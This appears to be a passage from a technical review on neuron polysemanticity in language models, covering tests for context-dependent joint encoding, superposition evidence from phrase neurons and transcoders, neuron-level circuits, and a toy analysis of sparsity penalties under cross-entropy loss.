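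The size of INT depends on the choice of texts as well as on the model. Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that its upper limit is proportional to how far changing the text moves the component and how far it moves the bypass. They also ranked GPT-2 small's attention heads by importance, once by removing activations and once by restoring them. When the paired texts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two rankings correlated at 0.996. On a name-completion task with less similar pairs, the correlation was 0.51. Two contrasts can be compared only if their text pairs are about equally far apart.

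A large contrast for a neuron would be informative, because a model's nonlinearity doesn't guarantee one. Kadu and colleagues tested two attention heads in GPT-2 small that help complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". One head feeds the other, which copies the right name to the output. When they held the second head's output fixed, changing the first head altered the second's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. They treat this result as exploratory, and it concerns two heads rather than a neuron and its context.

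### What each explanation predicts

The test has to separate a joint encoding from two other possibilities. The neuron may have one broad function, such as marking the end of a familiar phrase, that its readers use in the same way everywhere. Or a reader meant for one phrase may respond to the other by mistake. For a reader that responds to $N$ after "machine learning", the idealised predictions are:

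| Explanation | Neuron's effect with "learning" | Neuron's effect with "Francisco" | Contrast | Loss on "San Francisco" if this reader no longer receives $N$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint encoding | 1 | 0 | 1 | unchanged |
| One broad function | 1 | 1 | 0 | rises |
| Harmful confusion | 1 | 1 | 0 | falls |

The contrast alone can't distinguish a broad function from harmful confusion, so the test also has to measure the loss. The neuron's effect after "San Francisco" lowers the loss if the function is broad and raises it if the effect is harmful confusion. Real cases may also be mixed. A reader that still responds at 0.2 in the wrong context has a contrast of 0.8, and that response may raise the loss very little.

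A large contrast also doesn't prove that the neuron has two functions. The "bank" neuron would show one if a reader responds to it only when "river" is present too, so tests on the neuron's inputs are still necessary.

The choice of outcome also matters. If the outcome is the sum $R_1 + R_2$, switching on $N$ adds 1 in either context, so the contrast is zero even though both readers separate the uses perfectly. Measures that pool many predictions, such as the overall loss, can hide a joint encoding in the same way. Measuring one reader, or the difference in score between two predicted words, is safer.

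### Interactions that softmax and normalisation create

A model turns its output scores, called logits, into probabilities with the softmax function. This can make the neuron's effect on a probability differ between contexts even when no component reads the neuron and the context together. Suppose that, in a choice between two words, the neuron and the context each independently add 2 to the logit difference, which is one word's logit minus the other's.

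If the logit difference starts at −4, the first word's probability is 0.02 with neither input, 0.12 with either one and 0.50 with both. The contrast is 0.50 − 0.12 − 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.28. If the logit difference starts at 0, the probabilities are 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98, and the contrast is −0.28. The contrast in the logit difference is zero in both cases, so the logit difference is the better measure.

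Normalisation can have a similar effect. Suppose a neuron adds 1 to a reader's input when the scale $\sigma$ is 1. If the new context raises $\sigma$ to 1.25, the neuron adds only 0.8, which produces a contrast of 0.2 even if the reader is a plain weighted sum. Researchers can remove this part of the contrast by using the same $\sigma$ in all four runs, or by testing a model with a constant scale, such as the GPT-2 versions that Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned.

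### Sorting a neuron's firings by their cause

The four-run test requires a guess about the neuron's uses. Several methods produce one by grouping the inputs that activate a neuron according to which of its incoming connections caused the activation.

Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, multiplies the vector entering the MLP layer by the neuron's reading weights, entry by entry:

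$$e = h \odot w$$

The entries of $e$ sum to the neuron's input before the activation function, so they show what contributed to the neuron firing. Foote collected up to 100 texts for each neuron in GPT-2 small, all with at least 75% of the neuron's maximum activation, and clustered them by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. The median distance was 0.21 within clusters and 0.73 between them. Clustering on $h$ alone separated the texts less clearly, with median distances of 0.31 and 0.63. One neuron's common use appeared almost 50 times as often as a rare one, so a short list of top texts could easily have missed the rare use.

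These clusters depend on the coordinates used for the residual stream, and the architecture doesn't favor any particular choice. Take a neuron with $w = (1, 1)$ and two inputs, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Their embeddings are also $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, so they look like two separate uses. If we rotate the stream by 45 degrees so that $w$ becomes $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$, both embeddings become $(1, 0)$. The neuron computes the same thing as before, but its two uses now look like one. The streams of trained models do align with the axes to some extent, which may be why the method works as well as it does.

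*PURE* avoids this problem by working with the neurons of the layer below, which do have a privileged basis. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues took the 100 images that most strongly activate a neuron in the second-to-last layer of an image classifier. For each image, they multiplied each lower neuron's activation by its gradient, which measures how strongly it affects the neuron under study. They then clustered the results and treated each cluster as a "virtual" neuron. One neuron split into a virtual neuron for hairy dogs and another for mazes. Measured with CLIP, an independent image model, the clusters were more coherent than clusters based on the activations of the neuron's whole layer.

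Dreyer and colleagues do not examine what happens downstream of the neuron, and the second-to-last layer would be poorly suited to such a test because its output feeds only into the class scores. Each score is a weighted sum, so a given change in the neuron's activation changes the score by the same amount in every context.

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) goes further and splits the unit's weights. It computes the same entry-by-entry product as Foote for the unit's strongest activations, clusters the results, and replaces the unit with one subunit per cluster. If an incoming connection clearly matters more to some clusters than to the rest, the subunits for those clusters share its weight. Otherwise all subunits share it equally. The subunits' weights add up to the original weights, so their summed output is exactly the original one.

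In the image model DINOv2, the coherence of the images that most strongly activate a unit rose from 36 to 65 on a 100-point scale, while classification accuracy stayed at 84.3%. The best competing method on this measure reached 57 and lost over a percentage point of accuracy. In one layer of the language model Gemma 3 270M, Bağcı and colleagues got the highest score for predicting how strongly a unit fires on new text, but some sparse autoencoders and transcoders did better on three other tests. The Gemma units are outputs of the MLP's second matrix, and so coordinates of what the layer writes to the stream, not MLP neurons as defined here.

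Bağcı and colleagues also intervened on a model that describes images, suppressing the subunits that support an object, such as a cake. They scored the intervention by multiplying the share of captions that no longer mentioned the object by the share of other objects that remained in the captions. At the best settings, subunits scored 39 out of 100, the best sparse autoencoder 32 and the original units 23, which shows that subunits allow more selective changes.

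Splitting a neuron into subunits does not show how the unmodified model separates the neuron's uses, because its later layers receive only the sum of the subunits. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) does not show this either, because it swaps image patches and measures the neuron's own activation. These methods are most useful for choosing the contexts for the four runs.

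### When a shared word looks like two uses

Grouping inputs can mislead if they have a word in common. Ait Hou and Hwa, whose finding that many "bank" neurons simply detect the word came up earlier, used a two-by-two design of their own. They compared MLP activity between pairs of sentences that shared the word and its sense, only the word, only the sense, or neither. The share of the overlap due to the word is

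$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{\text{same word only} - \text{same sense only}}{\text{both} - \text{neither}}$$

A positive value means that sharing a word makes activity more similar than sharing a meaning does. Across 407 words, $R_{\text{lex}}$ in GPT-2 fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last. In LLaMA-2-70B, it averaged 0.45 over all layers.

Part of this may just be the token's own encoding, which is in the stream from the start. In GPT-2, that encoding alone has a ratio of 0.71. The ratio is slightly above 0.71 in the first MLP layer and below it in every later layer. These results are as consistent with word identity gradually fading as with it playing an active role. For neurons that standard scores flagged as polysemantic, about 57% of the input pairs that activated them shared a word form, although this figure covers only words with several senses.

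Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. Between 18% and 36% of the features active on these words did not distinguish their senses, and a dictionary four times as large did no better. One feature fired about equally for both senses of 232 different words, including "foot", "church" and "cell". A test of joint encoding can address this by using contexts with no words in common, like the two phrases for $N$, and by checking whether the neuron also fires for synonyms.

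### When a connection in the weights does nothing useful

Inspecting the weights for later neurons that read neuron $i$ cannot reliably replace interventions. If a later neuron reads the direction $r$, the product $r \cdot w_i$ gives the strength of its direct connection to neuron $i$. But directions in a crowded stream overlap, so a product can be large without serving any purpose. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls these interference weights. In a toy model that represented 128 features in 16 dimensions, real and interference weights overlapped in size, so a cut-off could not separate them.

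A trained language model provides a clear case. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, trained a one-layer transformer without normalisation and computed the direct connections between its tokens, transcoder features and outputs. The token "IN" has its largest connection to the output "utions", a continuation that never follows it in the training text. They score each connection in two ways:

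- **Effectiveness** is how much the connection changes the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse.
- **Helpfulness** is how much the loss rises, on average, when they remove the connection. A negative value means that the connection does harm.

The connection from "IN" to "utions" is harmful, but it is about a thousandth as effective as the token's most effective connections, because other contributions outweigh it. Many connections matter even less. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only 0.01 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). The most effective connections were overwhelmingly helpful, while moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful.

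Another example is a feature that fires on newlines in computer code. It depends on attention to earlier code, and negative weights from other whitespace tokens keep it from firing on them. Its largest positive direct connections come from the position in the text, but they are misleading, because position also reaches the feature through attention and the two contributions nearly cancel.

For a shared neuron, one needs to compute both scores separately for each context, because an average would hide differences between them. Turner and colleagues found that a single connection typically helps on some tokens and hurts on others. In a joint encoding, the connection from $N$ to $R_2$ should be effective and helpful after "machine learning" and ineffective after "San Francisco". If it is effective in both places but harmful after "San Francisco", $R_2$ is not separating the two uses.

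### What ablation and steering should do

Ablating a neuron means replacing its activation with zero or with its average. Setting $N$ to zero should switch off $R_1$ on "San Francisco" and $R_2$ on "machine learning", and should have no effect on text where $N$ is inactive. The loss should rise in both contexts, but for different predicted words. If $N$ has one broad function, the same kind of prediction should get worse in both.

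An ablation that has no effect is hard to interpret, because another component may do the same job. GPT-2's name-completion circuit contains backup heads that look unimportant until researchers remove the main ones. According to Vaidvanathan and colleagues, a negative interaction hides the backup heads' contribution. In the two-phrase example, a second neuron that detects "machine learning" directly from its tokens would make $N$ look useless when ablated.

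Ait Hou and Hwa came closest to such a test on language-model neurons when they ablated 142 GPT-2 neurons at a time for 53 words with two senses. Ablating neurons that fired more for one sense mainly affected that sense. In one group, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose by 2.62 on the matching sentences and by 0.10 on the others. Ablating neurons that fired equally for both senses had little effect on either, changing perplexity by −0.07 and +0.17.

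If downstream components combined these neurons with context, the damage should have appeared in both senses of "bank", so the result gives no sign of joint encoding there. But this is weak evidence against joint encoding, because random groups of neurons changed perplexity by up to 0.64, and a neuron that detects "bank" may be redundant while the word itself is still in the residual stream.

Steering, which means setting an activation to a chosen value, can also show how a reader combines its inputs. If we set $N$ to 1 in "I am learning", $R_2$ should respond as if the text said "machine learning", and $R_1$ should not fire. But if we set $N$ to 2, $R_2$ computes 2 + 0 − 1 = 1 on "San Francisco", so it fires for the wrong phrase. A gated reader that computes $\text{Swish}(N)\,c_L$ stays at zero on "San Francisco" however large $N$ becomes. Researchers should therefore try several steering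 strengths. If an effect is confined to one context at normal activations but spreads to others at higher ones, that suggests a threshold. If it never spreads, that suggests multiplication.

Steering $N$ also affects the output layer without passing through $R_1$ or $R_2$. If the direction that $N$ writes raises the scores of words from both uses, increasing $N$ raises them in every context. The predicted word may still fit the context because other parts of the stream raise its score. To attribute that fit to a particular reader, researchers have to change $N$ only in that reader's input.

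## What has been seen in trained language models?

The neuron that Chen and Olah reported came from a small transformer, and nobody seems to have published a comparable demonstration for a full-size language model. The evidence from larger models is indirect, because it mostly concerns what makes neurons fire and how much they affect the output, with little on how later components read them.

### Phrase neurons in early layers

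Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, searched the Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) for neurons that detect phrases such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. For each of 21 phrases, they trained probes that could use only a few neurons from one layer, and tested whether the probes could distinguish text containing the whole phrase from text containing just one of its words. Many single neurons were enough to do this almost perfectly.

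When Gurnee and colleagues ran the models on much more text, the same neurons also fired for many different, unrelated word sequences. One neuron in an early layer of the smallest model fires for both "prime factors" and "International Coven". A reader couldn't guess either use from the texts that activate it most strongly. In 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe".

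Neurons that each respond to many different inputs can identify a phrase in combination. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that all activate for "social security". Other inputs can activate each one more strongly, but few activate all three. The sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other word combination in the data. The researchers believe this was the first example of superposition among neurons in a real language model.

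Phrases suit this scheme because at most one can occur at any position. An idealised model of phrase detection in superposition predicts large reading weights and strongly negative offsets. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern mainly in the first quarter of the MLP layers.

These results favour ordinary superposition, in which several neurons in the same layer together indicate a feature. A later component could identify "social security" from the three neurons, but the results don't show that any component does, because the researchers summed the activations themselves. Their probes also read only one layer's neurons at a time, so they could not have found a joint encoding across layers.

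Gurnee and colleagues write that when the "prime factors" neuron fires, the model gets mixed signals about which phrase is present. That is true for a component that reads only this neuron. But early in the model, the residual stream usually still holds the current token, which is "factors" in one case and part of "Coven" in the other. A component that also reads this token could use it to tell the two cases apart, as $R_2$ uses "learning".

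A feature that takes several neurons to identify isn't always in superposition. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a living female soccer player, whom a model could represent with three neurons that each have one meaning. This is unlikely to explain "social security", because its three neurons fire for many unrelated things.

Some neurons in the middle layers seem to respond to one kind of text, such as French or Go code. Setting the French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model and 0.2% in the largest, and barely changed the loss on other text. Such neurons could supply the context that a joint encoding needs, like the "legal text" feature in the earlier example. These results don't show that any reader combines this context with an ambiguous neuron.

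### A larger phrase test

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Stepan Shabalin and Mateusz Piotrowski extended the phrase test to 1,500 two-word phrases and compared neurons with transcoder features. For each phrase, they used 1,600 texts that contain it and 1,600 that contain only one of its words. They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a text with the phrase above one without it (0.5 for guessing).

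Neurons reached a mean AUC of 0.988. But Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the web text on which each phrase's best neuron fires most strongly almost never contained the phrase. The table gives the AUC range over the first six layers of two models, for one-unit and eight-unit probes.

| | AUC, one unit | AUC, eight units | Phrase appears in the top text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, neurons | 0.854–0.891 | 0.982–0.991 | 0.0% |
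| Gemma 3 4B, transcoder | 0.964–0.988 | 0.988–0.996 | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, neurons | 0.946–0.960 | 0.990–0.995 | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, transcoder | 0.977–0.992 | 0.996–0.999 | 21.7% |

A neuron can score well for a phrase without being specific to it, because the texts without the phrase rarely contain the other phrases that activate the neuron. The two-phrase neuron $N$ would get a perfect score for "machine learning", even though the text that activates it most could be about San Francisco.

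The test therefore supports the smaller-scale finding by Gurnee and colleagues that early neurons take part in detecting many phrases and hardly any neuron is dedicated to one. This is compatible with both kinds of code. The gain from using eight neurons instead of one somewhat favours ordinary superposition, since it shows that other neurons in the layer help to identify the phrase.

The 75.6% tells us less about the model than it seems to, because the Qwen transcoder in the table had a special training objective. An ordinary transcoder reached a similar AUC, but its best features had the phrase in their top text only 2.6% of the time. Whether a dictionary contains phrase features thus depends heavily on how researchers train it, and Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the original model represents these features.

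The study also tested Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, which has many separate groups of neurons, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. In this model, the best neuron's top text contained the phrase 20.1% of the time. If neurons share phrases because there are too few neurons, a model with many more neurons should have less sharing, and this result suggests that it does. But a shortage of neurons could lead to either kind of code.

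### Strong and weak firings of the same neuron

How ambiguous a neuron looks depends on which of its activations one examines. Shabalin and Piotrowski showed a language model ten excerpts that activate one neuron and ten that activate another, and asked it which neuron a further excerpt belonged to. The model did about as well for neurons as for transcoder features when the excerpts came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse for neurons when they came from the whole range.

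The weak firings may not matter much to the output. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons at each token, set the rest to zero and trained a linear map to correct the layer's output. This changed the model's predictions less than replacing the MLP layers with transcoders did, even though the transcoders reproduced the layers' outputs more accurately. If the predictions depend mainly on strong firings, later layers may not need to separate all the uses that appear among the weak ones.

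Even a neuron's stronger firings can fall into several groups. For each of 50 random neurons in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, researchers sorted up to 4,096 of the strongest firings into 16 clusters according to what the other neurons in the layer were doing. Given example texts from two clusters of the same neuron, a language model assigned a new text to the right cluster 93% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the examples were instead texts that activate the four other neurons most typical of each cluster, the language model was still right 76% of the time.

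This favours ordinary superposition, because it shows that other neurons in the layer carry information about which use is present. But those neurons compute their activations from the residual stream, so the stream must also have differed between the clusters before the layer acted. A joint encoding would therefore also have the information it needs, and the clusters don't show whether later layers rely on the other neurons or on the stream.

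One case suggests that neurons do add up in this way. Asked to translate the Russian word for "red", Gemma 3 4B activates three neurons in layer 22:

- The first fires for "red", but also for words such as "transparent" and "visible".
- The second fires for colour words in general.
- The third fires for "red", "ted" and "teddy".

One transcoder feature for "red" writes along a direction close to a weighted sum of four neurons that have "red" in common, with most of the weight on the first two. The sum has a cosine of 0.85 with the feature's direction, compared with 0.73 for the first neuron alone. Ablations also showed that the first two neurons together help the model predict "red". This is better evidence for ordinary superposition than the clusters are, because it includes an effect on the output. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat it as preliminary because it is a single case.

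The texts that activate a neuron can form clear clusters even when the neuron's uses are related. *NeuronScope* (2026) reports a neuron whose activating texts form three clusters. One contains common words with altered spelling, such as inserted characters, and another contains irregular strings with no recognisable word in them. Both could come from a single function, detecting odd spelling. The third cluster might still reflect a separate use, but the clustering alone doesn't support one kind of code over the other.

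### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski's main finding is that transcoders often learn copies of the model's own neurons. They call a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if its reading and writing directions both have a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7, with those of the same neuron. They counted neuron features in 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

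Neuron features are a minority of each dictionary but fire far more often than the rest. At a threshold of 0.7, they made up 14% to 59% of active features in the second half of the layers, and more than half in seven of the 13 transcoders. At a threshold of 0.6, their share two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 27B was 82.8%. For most transcoders, the share was lower in the first half of the layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that neurons in those layers may be more polysemantic, which would fit the early phrase neurons.

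They also trained transcoders of increasing width on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. The layer has 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 if positive and negative activations count separately. For each width, the table shows how many neurons have a writing direction that at least one feature matches, and how many features reappeared when they retrained the transcoder from a different random start.

| Features in the dictionary | Neurons matched | Features that reappeared | Neuron features among these |
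|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 78% | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 65,000 | 87% | 13,000 | 9,600 |
| 128,000 | 90% | 16,500 | 11,100 |
| 256,000 | 93% | 20,400 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 93% | 22,000 | 10,500 |

Even with a million features, the number of features that reappeared was only slightly higher than the number of signed neurons. This does not hold for every training method. A transcoder with 262,000 features and a different activation function, JumpReLU, had about 67,000 features that reappeared but only 13,000 neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain what the other reappearing features are.

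Neuron features also account for most of a transcoder's resemblance to the MLP layer's computation. The researchers compared how the outputs of the transcoder and the layer respond to small changes in the input. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the whole transcoder and its neuron features alone both scored about 0.3, while its other features together scored about 0.05.

The copied neurons could still have more than one meaning each, because a transcoder only has to reproduce the layer's output. $N$ adds the same vector for both of its phrases, so one feature that copies $N$ is as accurate as two separate features would be.

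In ordinary superposition, several neurons fire together for each function, so the transcoder could use fewer active features by learning one feature for the whole group. The many neuron features in late layers are therefore some evidence against heavy use of ordinary superposition there, but they don't show whether those neurons each have one meaning or are part of a joint encoding.

The "red" example shows that a feature that copies a neuron can be ambiguous in the same way as the neuron. In a transcoder from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection, the feature that copies the first of the three neurons also fires for both "red" and "transparent".

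### Circuits made of neurons

Researchers can also count how many neurons a model needs for a task. A circuit is the set of components responsible for a behaviour, and researchers generally expected circuits made of neurons to be much larger than circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) closed this gap in size by changing the method in two ways.

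1. **They used the neurons' activations.** Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output, which lie in the residual stream and have no privileged basis. Switching to activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

2. **They ranked neurons with a method called RelP.** The usual method, Integrated Gradients, averages gradients at several points between two inputs. RelP treats the model as linear around one input by holding the attention patterns, the normalisation scale and the gating factor inside Swish fixed. It then multiplies the change in a neuron's activation by the resulting gradient, which takes one backward pass through the model instead of the ten they used for Integrated Gradients.

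Arora and colleagues' main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They used four sentence types, each with 300 pairs of sentences for finding the circuit and 40 for testing it. To test a circuit, they set every neuron outside it to its average activation and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained. They also ablated the circuit to check that the preference disappeared. About 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both measures, as good as circuits of SAE features.

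They then studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" in the chat version of the model. For the Dallas question, they found 257 important neurons, picked 23 with clear descriptions, and sorted those into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, led the model to name the capital of another state. For most of the 50 questions in their dataset, they could change the top answer from the capital to the state by adjusting one neuron.

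These findings show that individual neurons matter, but they favour neither joint encoding nor ordinary superposition. In the agreement test, the attention layers and the tokens' own encodings remained active, so the 200 neurons did not have to carry all the information, and any context needed to interpret a neuron could still reach the reader. All the sentences also tested the same skill, so the neurons' other uses would rarely have come up. $N$ would belong to the circuits for both "San Francisco" and "machine learning", and would look like a single-purpose neuron in each.

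RelP's ranking can't reveal a joint encoding either. RelP treats each reader as linear around one input, so it scores the neuron and the context separately and doesn't show whether the reader needs both.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gives further reasons for caution about such groups. On questions about capitals, setting 12 selected neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%. But replacing their activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect, because the neurons fired at nearly the same level every time. They therefore seemed to carry nothing specific to the question.

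In a second study, Yavuz used two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* through Simba to Scar. He copied in the activations of 12 neurons from the simpler question whose answer is Simba. Across three small models, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. He then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 and found that the full group was rarely necessary. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to cause this preference.

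In Yavuz's results, the effects of the neurons within a group mostly added up, but the same groups had much weaker effects on other questions. A joint encoding could produce this pattern, since context would determine what a neuron's activation does. The simpler explanation is that the other questions don't depend on those neurons. The near-additivity doesn't count against joint encoding, because it concerns how neurons combine on one question, not how a neuron's effect depends on context. The results therefore don't favour either kind of code.

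### How reading and writing directions align

The weights show what kinds of combination neurons can read. Gerstner and Schütze also compared the two reading directions of each gated neuron and found that, in all their models, the two were close to perpendicular for most neurons.

Gerstner and Schütze counted a neuron as writing along a direction it reads if the cosine between its write direction and that read direction had an absolute value above 0.5. In Llama-3.2-3B, 25% of neurons met this threshold, and up to half did in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these neurons were of a type they call conditional enrichment. Such a neuron strengthens the direction that its second input reads, but only if its gate detects another, roughly perpendicular direction.

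A neuron like this could read a joint encoding, as the gated reader of $N$ does, but its two reading directions often detect the same thing. Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron in OLMo-7B whose two reading directions both detect whether "well" is a likely next word. It fires most strongly on "Oh" when "well" comes next.

This is possible because two perpendicular directions can both point partly towards a third. The vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are perpendicular, but each has a cosine of about 0.71 with $(1, 1)$. A neuron that needs a positive component along both vectors is active in only a quarter of the plane, while a neuron with one reading direction would be active in half of it. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking. It makes a neuron more selective, so perpendicular reading directions alone are not evidence of joint encoding.

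Writing along a reading direction could also make a joint encoding easier to read. Suppose $N$ does not write along a fifth direction of its own, but adds 0.5 to each of the four directions it reads. The stream's value along the "learning" direction is then:

| Text | From the token | Added by $N$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| machine learning | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| I am learning | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| San Francisco | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

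A component that reads this one direction with a threshold of 1 responds only to "machine learning". It doesn't need to read $N$ separately, because $N$ has strengthened the word's signal that was already there.

The reinforcing neurons that Gerstner and Schütze found in early-middle layers are therefore compatible with joint encoding but aren't evidence for it, since a neuron with a single meaning can have the same weights. For their case studies, Gerstner and Schütze chose only neurons from the last few layers that they expected to be interpretable, and they warn that their interpretations may not carry over to polysemantic neurons.

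### The closest experiment to a direct test

Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, followed the influence of one neuron in layer 29 through the later layers of Qwen3-4B. They asked the model to pick a whole number from 1 to 30. When they raised the neuron's activation just before the answer, the reply changed from 17 to 15. Both numbers begin with the token "1", and the intervention ended before the model processed that token. Its effect must therefore have reached the second digit through what the attention layers had stored from the earlier position.

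Huang and Liu traced part of the effect to the attention heads in layer 33. They partly reversed it by replacing either the output of one head or the outputs of the other 31. The two replacements had almost the same direct effect on the output layer, favouring "7" over "5" by 0.022 and 0.023 nats. After the remaining layers had acted, the effects were 0.153 and 0.034 nats. Holding the outputs of the last two MLP layers fixed reduced the difference between these effects from 0.119 to 0.0025 nats.

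Later MLP layers can therefore change the effect of what earlier components write, as a joint encoding requires. But the two replacements added different vectors to the stream in the same context, so the later layers may respond more to one vector than to the other. A test of joint encoding has to add the same vector in different contexts.

Huang and Liu also raised the layer-29 neuron's activation by the same amount in 18 differently worded prompts. In every prompt, this made 17 less likely relative to 15. In 16 of them, the changes across all 30 numbers correlated at 0.96 or higher with the typical pattern for the other prompts. This looks more like one function that later layers respond to in much the same way each time. In separate experiments on the first digit, however, they found that later MLP layers made the response to the neuron vary between contexts.

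All of these prompts asked for a number. Huang and Liu did not establish whether the neuron has any unrelated use, so the experiment can't show whether later layers would tell two uses apart.

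## Why can a sparsity penalty favour neurons with several uses?

Allowing only a few neurons to be active at once doesn't always leave each with one meaning. It should if neurons have several uses because features are spread over overlapping groups of neurons. But *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes models trained to have only one neuron active at a time, and individual neurons were still polysemantic. No feature in these models can be a combination of neurons, which rules out superposition among them.

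Bricken and colleagues explain this with an example small enough to check by hand, which leaves out the residual stream. Adding the stream shows when a penalty on activity favours a joint encoding and when it makes no difference.

### One neuron and four features

Suppose exactly one of four features, A, B, C or D, is present at each position. All four are equally likely, and each is always followed by its own token. The model has a single neuron, which either fires or doesn't.

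If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts the right token on A and guesses among three tokens otherwise. The loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 0 + \tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 = 0.824$$

If the neuron fires on A or B, the model is always left with two equally likely tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 = 0.693$. The neuron with two uses gives better predictions, so training favours it.

The calculations below extend this example. Those without a named source are new, and nobody seems to have tested them in a trained model.

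A simple rule lies behind the two numbers. A neuron that fires on a share $p$ of inputs lowers the loss by

$$H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

starting from $\ln 4 = 1.386$ for a neuron that never fires. $H(p)$ is largest at $p = \frac{1}{2}$. A neuron reserved for one feature is therefore ideal only if that feature is present about half the time, and most features of text are far rarer.

The gap widens with more features. Suppose there are 100 equally likely features and ten neurons, and exactly one neuron is active on each input. The loss is $\ln 10 = 2.30$ if every neuron covers ten features, and $0.91 \ln 91 = 4.10$ if nine neurons have one feature each and the tenth covers the other 91.

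Bricken and colleagues attribute the preference to cross-entropy, the loss that language models train on. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right token. Under squared error, the two neurons in the four-feature example have the same average error. A three-way guess has a squared error of $(\frac{2}{3})^2 + 2(\frac{1}{3})^2 = \frac{2}{3}$, so the neuron for A averages $\frac{3}{4} \cdot \frac{2}{3} = \frac{1}{2}$. A two-way guess always has an error of $2(\frac{1}{2})^2 = \frac{1}{2}$. Sparse autoencoders train on squared error, so they avoid this particular problem.

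Whether a neuron shared by A and B counts as superposition depends on what else a decoder can read. For superposition, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, require that the features' directions overlap and that a single decoder can recover each feature to within a set error. No decoder can recover A or B from this neuron alone, because the neuron's output is the same for both. By that definition, the neuron is polysemantic without superposition. A decoder that also reads the rest of the stream may be able to recover both.

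### A price on each firing

Now suppose training adds a cost of $\lambda$ each time the neuron fires. Firing on A costs $\lambda/4$ on average, and firing on A or B costs $\lambda/2$. The neuron for A alone beats the shared neuron once

$$0.824 + \frac{\lambda}{4} < 0.693 + \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

which holds for $\lambda$ above 0.52. It beats silence as long as $\lambda$ is below 2.25. Within that range, the penalty does what its designers would hope and gives the neuron a single meaning.

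When features are rare, the range of $\lambda$ that favours a single use is narrower relative to the size of the penalty. With 1,000 equally likely features, a neuron with one use is best only for $\lambda$ between about 6.5 and 7.9. Above that range, the neuron never fires. At $\lambda = 3$, the best neuron still covers 47 features.

*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) describes the same trade-off in small trained networks. An L1 penalty that was too weak left more polysemantic neurons, and one that was too strong hurt performance on the task. Starting the neurons with negative offsets and no penalty produced about as many neurons with one meaning as the best L1 setting. So a penalty can reduce the sharing of neurons, depending on its strength and on the rest of the network.

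### When the stream supplies part of the answer

Suppose the residual stream carries one bit that separates {A, C} from {B, D}, which the current token might supply. The output layer reads both this bit and the neuron.

| Neuron fires on | Average penalty | Loss without the bit | Loss with the bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 1.386 | 0.693 |
| A | $\lambda/4$ | 0.824 | 0.347 |
| A or B | $\lambda/2$ | 0.693 | 0 |
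| A or C | $\lambda/2$ | 0.693 | 0.693 |

Together with the bit, the neuron for A or B identifies all four features. If the neuron fires, the feature is A when the bit indicates {A, C} and B when it indicates {B, D}. The neuron for A or C is useless because the stream already contains the same information. Sharing a neuron between features therefore helps only if the stream can tell them apart.

The shared neuron is better than both alternatives for every $\lambda$ below $2\ln 2 = 1.386$. At that value the first three options tie, and above it silence is best. The neuron for A alone is never the only best option, whereas without the bit it was best for $\lambda$ between 0.52 and 2.25.

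The two halves of the data can be treated separately. Telling A from C lowers the loss by 0.347 and adds $\lambda/4$ to the sparsity penalty. Telling B from D does the same. If the reduction in loss outweighs the added penalty for one distinction, it does for the other too, and a single neuron can make both.

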